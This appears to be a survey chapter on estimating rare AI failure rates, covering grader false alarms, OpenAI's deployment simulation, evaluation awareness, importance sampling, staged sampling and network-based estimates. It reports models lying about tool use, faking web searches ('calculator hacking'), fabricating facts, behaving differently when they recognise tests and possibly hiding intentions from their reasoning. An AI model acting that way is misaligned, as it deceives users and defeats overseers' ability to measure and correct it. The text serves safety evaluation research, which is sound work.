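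*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone reading a report of zero adverse events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### False alarms at low prevalence

Graders also flag harmless answers, and when failures are rare, these false alarms matter more than missed failures. Suppose a million answers include 10 true failures, and the grader catches all 10 but also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless answers. That adds about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its flags are correct. Counting every flag as a failure would give a rate of about 101 per 100,000, when the true rate is 1 per 100,000.

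False alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the problem is much more common than a rare high-stakes failure. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models recognise false entries in reference lists. If 2 per cent of the entries were false, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flagged as false would be genuine.

People can reread the 1,010 answers the grader flagged, though they couldn't read a million. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch the failures the grader missed. Making the grader less suspicious also reduces false alarms, but it can mean more missed failures. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which compared models as monitors of misbehaviour, the ones with fewer false alarms tended to miss more, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two kinds of error.

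Another remedy is to correct the flagged rate by calculation. Let s be the share of true failures that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Then

true rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with s and f estimated from answers whose correct labels are known. It works well for common behaviours, but for rare ones it requires an extremely precise estimate of f. In the example, the flagged rate is 0.101 per cent and f is 0.1 per cent, so the formula gives the right answer of 1 per 100,000. If the tester had estimated f as 0.09 per cent, the result would be 11 per 100,000. An estimate of 0.11 per cent would give a negative result, which researchers usually report as zero. To estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points, the tester would need nearly 400,000 harmless answers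 with reliable labels.

A grader's false alarms can themselves be so rare that a test of the grader records none. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a real case of this problem in newborn screening. Casey, whose parent co-wrote the paper, tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps 1 newborn in 250,000. The test was new, and none of the 13,000 babies screened earlier had tested positive. Casey certainly had the disorder if the test never gave false alarms, but the probability was only 1.7 per cent if its false-alarm rate was 3 in 13,000, the upper limit under the rule of three.

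To choose a value within this range, the three researchers started with an expected false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and gave it about as much weight as they would give to seeing one false alarm in 1,000 tests. Adding the 13,000 clean results lowered the expected rate to 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3 per cent probability of having the disorder. Other starting assumptions gave different probabilities. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy. The same uncertainty arises when an AI grader that raised no false alarms on 13,000 harmless answers flags a failure that occurs once in 250,000 answers.

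### Replaying real conversations

Even with a perfect grader, a developer who wants to know a new model's prevalence of failure has a problem, because nobody has used the model yet. *Deployment simulation*, the method that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI, replaces the missing conversations with those of the previous model. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and delete everything after it.
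2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Choose a grader prompt for every kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and freeze it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

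For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 for a town's population, the researchers would delete GPT-5.2's reply and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. The graders judge only this one reply, so they could miss a failure that develops over several turns between the user and the new model. In early experiments, however, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lies about tool use, with GPT-5 as the grader.

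The researchers made their "forecasts" for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, but then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April. They completed these final forecasts after the release but without knowing the outcome, because nobody on the team looked at the results from real use until 21 April.

### How accurate the forecasts were

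OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a forecast with this error would be 15 or about 6.7. Across the 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and any method that ranks them roughly correctly will get a high one. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

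It is harder to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. They looked at categories that both methods cover and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 92 per cent of cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 54 per cent.

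These percentages represent 12 and 7 of 13 cases, pooled over the three releases. In the five cases where only one method was right, it was the simulation. But three of these five concerned extremist content, where no model failed any challenging prompt, so Challenging Prompts could not predict a direction. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of the 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92 per cent without the number of cases, which makes the result seem much firmer than it is.

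The main test for GPT-5.4 was whether the simulation would forecast rates better than the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. It did not. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence for the simulation). These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
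|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools more than tripled, and the simulation forecast this very well. Its forecast for fabricated facts was so poor that it cancelled out this success under the test's scoring rule, which gives more weight to errors about common behaviours. A few categories therefore largely decided the result. The registered comparison had also contained a typing error, giving GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With this error, the p-value had been 0.20.

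The simulation did better than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that developers care most about large changes, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so we can also select categories by the size of the forecast change. The forecast differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them.

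The simulation also beat numerical forecasts from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected a mistake in those forecasts after seeing the results, and they warn against treating this comparison as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a replay of earlier conversations showed that the audit would have found it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these ChatGPT conversations. Because it was fairly common, it provides little evidence about how well the audit would find a rare one.

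The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. It implied that calculator hacking would fall by more than 80 per cent, but the observed rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. In the first simulation, the prompts come from GPT-5.4's own users, so any difference from its real rate must come mainly from the simulated environment. Comparing the two simulations shows the effect of using an older model's conversations. These two errors can partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate by luck.

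The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. The fix is encouraging, but only forecasts for later models can show whether it removed the large errors.

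Changes in the conversations still matter. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated its standing instructions during those weeks. Recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than the longer periods used in the study. In the system card reporting GPT-5.5's test results, OpenAI likewise cautions that its simulated rates reflect one point in time.

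An agent's situation is hard to recreate, and giving an untested model access to the real files and websites could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given its coding agent Codex, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They then gave a model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to identify the real one. At first it chose the simulated run in 11.6 per cent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, when the model simulating the tools could consult the original run, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses.

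OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. In September 2026, it reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur in 1 in 18,000.

### Whether the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low, however many samples the tester collects.

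Williams and colleagues used several measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how others oversee or judge it.

| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
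|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4 per cent | 5.1 per cent | 98.9 to 100 per cent |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12 per cent | 0.076 per cent | 0.84 to 76 per cent |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 per cent | 0.007 per cent | 0 to 26.8 per cent |

The traditional tests ranged from school mathematics problems to scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception. Many, such as exam-style questions, were easy to recognise from their format. In real use, the "tests" the model received came mostly from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

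The simulation's figures are even lower than those for real use. A reply to a forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that models suspect a test when tools fail or files change unexpectedly, and that this happens less often in a simulation that does not imitate tools.

These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.2 behaved well in the simulation merely because it recognised a test. They are less reassuring about a deceptive model, which might leave its suspicions out of its written reasoning. The averages could also hide a problem. If a model suspected a test in only 5 per cent of conversations, but these included every opportunity for serious harm, the simulation could miss all of its worst behaviour.

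### Checks by outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI, who don't have its users' conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting others publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

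WildChat is useful mainly for ordinary chat. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as promising to work in the background. About two-thirds of its WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting. Overall, 95 per cent of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but often not enough to tell whether a new model is better than the old one.

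Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, and some graders need it to recognise deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning may also become less useful to OpenAI, since future models could learn not to reveal their intentions in it.

Another weakness of OpenAI's forecasts is that the company assessed its own models with its own graders. Because the same graders produced both the forecast and the later "observed" rate, agreement between the two shows that the simulation can predict what the graders will flag. If a grader wrongly flags 30 of 100,000 harmless replies in both cases, the forecast will look accurate even if the model never misbehaves. Deception that the grader can't recognise will be missing from both rates. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier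 system cards, and registering the forecasts made them harder to adjust later, but outsiders can't relabel the private conversations to check the results.

The same concern arises when OpenAI's models judge those of competitors. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 look for misaligned behaviour in 15 models from four companies, and they acknowledge that it might favour OpenAI's. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge gave almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could favour OpenAI's models. A judge from another company, or human labels on a random sample of the answers, would be a better check.

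### The lowest rates that simulation can measure

According to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a failure at this rate would occur once on average, with a 37 per cent chance of not occurring at all. Estimating the rate to within a factor of two would take several times as many replies. Even a grader with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce two false alarms for every real failure.

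The limit is higher for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted that these would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 or more. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least 10 times, and calculated that a behaviour this common would almost certainly appear that often in 700,000 conversations. The audit found nothing new. If it can miss a behaviour that appears 10 or 20 times, the true limit is higher still.

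A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Developers therefore need other methods for failures this rare, such as sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

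## How are rates estimated when they are too low to sample?

Counting failures discards most of the information in a model's answers. An answer that was one unlikely token away from being harmful counts as harmless, just like an answer that was never close. Researchers have used several methods that keep some of this information to estimate rates as low as one in a billion.

The methods estimate different things. Some estimate a single prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled response to it shows the failure. Others estimate what share of randomly drawn prompts lead to failure when the model always chooses its most likely token. An estimate of one in a million can therefore mean that a particular prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of failure on each try, or that one prompt in a million fails every time.

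### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Suppose a developer measures the probability that each of 1,000 test prompts elicits a harmful response, and finds that none is high. After release, the model receives a million prompts, and the highest probability among them is likely to exceed any in the test. Researchers at Anthropic forecast how much higher it will be by extrapolating from how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

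They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p).

A higher probability gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the highest ones lie on a straight line:

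Q(n) = c + d × log n,

where Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n reaches. They find c and d by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, and then extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁵. The scores are −2.63 and −2.44, so the score rises by 0.18 each time n grows tenfold. Extending the line by two more steps gives a score of −2.08 for the 1-in-100,000 prompt, or a probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Equivalently, each step multiplies the size of the exponent by 5/6, so it falls from 6 to 5 and, after two more steps, to 3.47.

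Small errors in the test grow as the line is extended to rarer prompts. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would be about 1.3 × 10⁻³, almost four times the original forecast.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small sets of these prompts as tests and larger sets as simulated deployments. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72 per cent were. A factor of ten is a generous margin, since forecasts of 0.1 and 10 per cent would both fall within it if the true probability were 1 per cent.

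Underestimates are the more dangerous error, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst prompt in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler baseline, the *log-normal* method. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecast depends mostly on ordinary prompts.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each topic. The researchers could calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling, but the measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information. They also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and searched them for a revealing keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half. Sampling 100 answers cannot reveal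 a probability much below 1 per cent, so this version works only for models already fairly close to failing.

The method also worked when no user was malicious. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The errors were larger, at 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline, when no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from how it acts as an agent.

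Even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure, the total risk can be high. The chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts receives one answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. The researchers could also forecast this total risk from 1,000 prompts, with an average error of a factor of about 20.

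All these forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the test and that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the researchers did not study what happens when the kind of prompt changes. The method can also miss a failure that occurs only on prompts with a specific trigger. Model B from the earlier comparison always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of including none of the prompts that cause failure, and then every elicitation probability is zero and there is no line to fit.

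### Sampling from a less safe model

In *importance sampling*, researchers draw answers from a second model that fails often and then correct for the difference between the two models. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the second model, called the *proposal*, gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

sum over all y of p(y) × h(y) = sum over all y of q(y) × [p(y) ÷ q(y)] × h(y).

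The left side is the original model's failure rate, and the right side is an average over the proposal's answers, with each harmful answer weighted by p(y) ÷ q(y). A researcher can therefore estimate this rate by sampling from the proposal, adding up the weights of the harmful answers and dividing by the number of samples.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the proposal does so half the time. If the proposal makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of about 4 per cent. If the researcher had drawn the 500 answers from the original model instead, there would have been a 95 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

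Angell and colleagues used this method on the small open models whose harmful answers they had also counted by sampling. They built the proposals by *activation steering*, which changes the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations on unsafe examples, subtracted the average on safe ones, and added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. This makes harmful answers more likely without retraining.

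A strongly steered model writes harmful answers that are of little use because the original model would almost never give them. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the proposal close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities at each step and letting the original model finish the answer after the first few tokens. They used an automatic search on a tenth of the prompts to choose the amount of steering, the mixture and when to switch models.

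The method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. It generally matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, although the researchers tested only 20 leading questions for each.

The researchers checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt, which is enough to measure a probability of 1 in 1,000 but not much lower ones. For one request, the method estimated a 5 in a trillion probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully. For another, it estimated about one in a million, which was also too low to confirm by counting. Phi-4 answered this second request far more readily after it was reworded.

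The main assumption is that the proposal produces every important kind of failure often enough. Suppose the original model fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000, through two kinds of harmful answer. Kind 1 has a probability of 0.00001 under the original model and 0.5 under the proposal. Kind 2 has a probability of 0.00009 under the original model but only 0.0001 under the proposal. In 95 per cent of runs with 500 samples, kind 2 never appears, and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. If it appears once, the estimate is about 18 times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but a single run will probably give a rate that is much too low, along with about 250 harmful examples that seem to support it.

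Long answers make this harder, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the proposal makes each of 200 tokens 5 per cent more likely than the original does, the answer's weight is about 1/17,000. This could be a serious problem for agents, whose runs may last many thousands of tokens.

Importance sampling also changes the effect of a grader's false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in a million, half the answers sampled from the proposal distribution are failures, and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers. A run of 500 samples then includes about 250 harmless answers, and about 97.5% of runs contain no false alarm. In the other runs, a single false alarm with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly 4,000 times the true rate. Researchers can catch this by rereading the few flagged answers with the largest weights.

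Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that steering needs examples of the failure, which may be hard to obtain. Their method instead adjusts the parameters of a copy of the model, step by step, to make the failure more likely. It needs no examples, but it does need a *surrogate*, a smooth measure of how close the copy is to failing. A penalty keeps the copy near the original, and the method tightens this penalty when a few samples start to dominate the total sample weight.

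The researchers tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, each with an independently estimated reference value. For the rarest events of the simplest type, in which a given token has to appear, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of adjusting the copy. The estimates were still imprecise. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the reference, averaged over events. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters, and the larger model tested, Gemma 2, has 2.6 billion. The study did not test anything resembling an agent that might delete a firm's records.

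### Reaching a failure in stages

A tester can also break a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. Let F be the failure, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be milder events on the way to it, such that every case of a later event is also a case of the earlier ones. Then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ₋₁).

If each of six factors is 0.1, their product is one in a million, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of 10 per cent. Engineers developed this method, called *subset simulation*, to estimate how often structures fail.

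*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models under the name RARETRAP. The paper studied two behaviours that waste computing resources. In *over-generation*, the model writes at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt. In *degenerate repetition*, nearly all of the answer repeats the same short sequences of words.

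The method needs a precise way to draw random prompts. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers and uses a *surrogate* to turn them into a 40-token prompt. The surrogate here is a language model whose internal map of tokens guides the choice of tokens. The prompts need not be sentences that anyone would write. A small change to the 200 numbers changes the prompt, so the method can explore variations on a prompt that has already led to a long answer.

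The run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning effort set to high, had four stages:

1. The researchers drew 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. Starting from those 100 prompts, they made small random changes to obtain 900 more, and accepted a change only if the answer still had at least 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new set had at least 1,719 tokens.
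3. They repeated this with 1,719 tokens as the minimum, and the longest tenth had at least 8,118.
4. They repeated it again with 8,118 as the minimum, and about 33.5 per cent of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The run used 3,700 answers in total. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced about 1.2 answers of that length on average, with a 29 per cent chance of producing none.

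Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on both behaviours, but tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on over-generation. Every model showed each behaviour it was tested for. In 16 of the 40 evaluations of open models, the behaviour was common enough to estimate its rate from the first 200 random prompts. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3 per cent of prompts. In nearly all of these, it used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text.

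The estimates depend heavily on which surrogate supplies the prompts, as these rates of over-generation show:

| Model | Prompts from the model's own token map | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's token map |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5 per cent | 0.93 per cent |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
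| Qwen3-14B | 0.33 per cent | 0.39 per cent |

Nemotron's rate changes by a factor of almost 60, although the model is the same. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are controlled reference measures, not estimates of prevalence in deployment. The second column compares the models fairly because they all receive prompts from the same distribution, but a user who writes normal sentences can't conclude that GPT-5.4 will fail to answer 1.3 per cent of them. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73 per cent of the random prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the model's low rate is partly due to the filter.

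The researchers also sampled directly in four configurations of model and behaviour. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95 per cent interval of the direct count. The researchers make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities. Different prompts can lead to answers of the same length, and these ties may cause error by distorting the share that passes a stage.

The stages depend on a measurable quantity that rises on the way to the failure. Length has this property, because an 8,000-token answer is closer to 20,000 tokens than a 500-token answer is. Many dangerous actions have no obvious equivalent. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent issuing a combination of commands that deletes important data. If a run ends without deletion, there may be no way to tell from it how close the agent came.

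In principle, the perfect measure is the probability that the failure will still occur, given what the model has written so far. But calculating it means summing over all possible continuations, and GPT-2 Small can write about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of only ten tokens. Before the first token, this measure equals the failure rate the researcher is trying to find. In practice, researchers have to use a rough substitute, such as a grader's rating of how harmful a partial answer looks. If the substitute misses one route to failure, the stages will tend to lead away from that route.

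Testers can also divide the writing of a single answer into stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method from physics called *weighted ensemble* sampling. The original model writes all the text, without steering or retraining, but the method devotes more of the sampling budget to informative partial answers. In its usual form, if the method continues one partial answer in ten copies, each copy gets a tenth of that partial answer's weight, so the copying does not inflate the final estimate.

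### Estimating from the inside of the network

Importance sampling and staged sampling both have to find failures. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any input that causes it. One aim is to detect deceptive models that a search might never catch. This could be possible because their networks would still contain whatever produces the harmful action.

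The center illustrates the idea with a detector that recognises an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

Nobody could confirm by sampling how often all 20 features are active at once, but a researcher can measure how often each one is active on a few thousand ordinary inputs. The weakness of this method is that multiplying those rates assumes the features are independent. Suppose each feature is active on 1 in 100 inputs. If the same situations activated all 20, the probability that all were active at once would be 1 in 100. With only two features, it would be 1 in 10,000 if they were independent, and 1 in 200 if the second was active half of the time that the first was.

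A more general version tracks the activations through the network layer by layer. The researcher describes the possible inputs mathematically, for example with a multidimensional bell curve, then calculates which bell curve best fits the activations after each layer and uses the last one to estimate the probability of the harmful output. Real activations don't follow bell curves exactly, and small errors in the extremes of each layer can add up. A model of the activations that describes typical inputs well may also leave out a feature that matters only for catastrophes. The center acknowledged that its experiments had not surpassed importance sampling, and that nobody yet knew how to build the catastrophe detector that the method assumes.

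Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating such rates in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random input text, such as strings of English words or computer code. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's most likely next token was a particular target token, and they chose targets for which this happened on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source to find the true rates, but allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

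Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling, which search for inputs that make the target token more likely. An alternative, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, divides the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If each part is extreme in 1 run in 10,000, the method can estimate that both are extreme in 1 run in 100 million, even if this never happened in a real run. The estimate assumes that the two parts are independent.

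All the methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton still prefer to pursue the alternatives, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. The true rates in their study are also less certain than they appear, because a token with a rate of 1 in a billion would come up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

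*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes calculations that pass summaries of a distribution, such as its mean and variance, through a simple type of neural network. In some cases they were over 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing, and their advantage grew as the probability being estimated fell. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights, and training creates the kind of dependence between features that makes such calculations difficult.

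### Scoring an estimate of a tiny rate

Which method is best depends on how errors are scored. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10 million. Under squared error, an estimate of 1 in a million counts as 100 times worse than an estimate of 1 in 100 million, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. Squared error would also give a very good score to a method that always estimated zero when rates are this low.

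Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true rate r to the estimate e:

loss = r/e − ln(r/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high now has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. This loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting an honest estimate. But an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no failure. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would have in practice.

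Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a scoring rule without this problem:

loss = integral from r to e of (t − r) ÷ (t + ε)^α dt.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. The two errors count equally when α is about 1.5, and higher values penalise underestimates more. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's loss. Parulekar and Liu also multiply each loss by a power of the true rate, so that only the relative error matters when comparing rates of very different sizes.

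They applied it to Wu and Hilton's test, without the fitted adjustment, and added a method of their own. The new method uses stages, but it explores possible activations instead of possible prompts and measures progress by the target token's lead over its rivals. When errors in both directions counted equally, the new method beat all the others on two of the three models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the third. With α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the new method because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The two forms of importance sampling often returned zero for these tokens.

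The best method depends partly on the purpose. A developer may prefer estimates that err on the high side for a model that could help someone make a weapon. But if every high estimate leads to weeks of investigation, the developer may prefer a method that is usually more accurate, even if its estimates are sometimes far too low. The new method's largest underestimates came from an inaccurate description of the activations, so more compute would not have corrected them.

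### Producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour

To fix a failure, a developer needs examples of it as well as its rate. The examples should be representative, because a fix for an odd version of the failure may not affect the usual one. Representative examples would also improve importance sampling, since the ideal proposal distribution produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model.

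In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods do this. They had Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, generate 50 million short answers to each of 20 real user prompts. They then used a simple text search to label the answers for seven behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. From these they chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour with rates between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. Because they had hundreds of real examples of each combination, they could compare a method's output with them.

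A method had to produce the behaviour in at least 10 per cent of its answers, using no more than twice the usual compute per answer. Xun and colleagues then scored the method on coverage, which falls if it rarely produces examples that are common in reality, and realism, which falls if it often produces examples that the original model would hardly ever give.

No method was accurate while using little compute. Writing a system prompt that encourages the behaviour, or steering the activations, takes little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Training the model on real examples of the behaviour gave results that kept improving and caught up after about a million runs. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier research clearly beat this approach. In one comparison, the model trained on real examples gave such examples a probability that was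 typically about 22 times too low, compared with about 80 billion times too low for the best system prompt.

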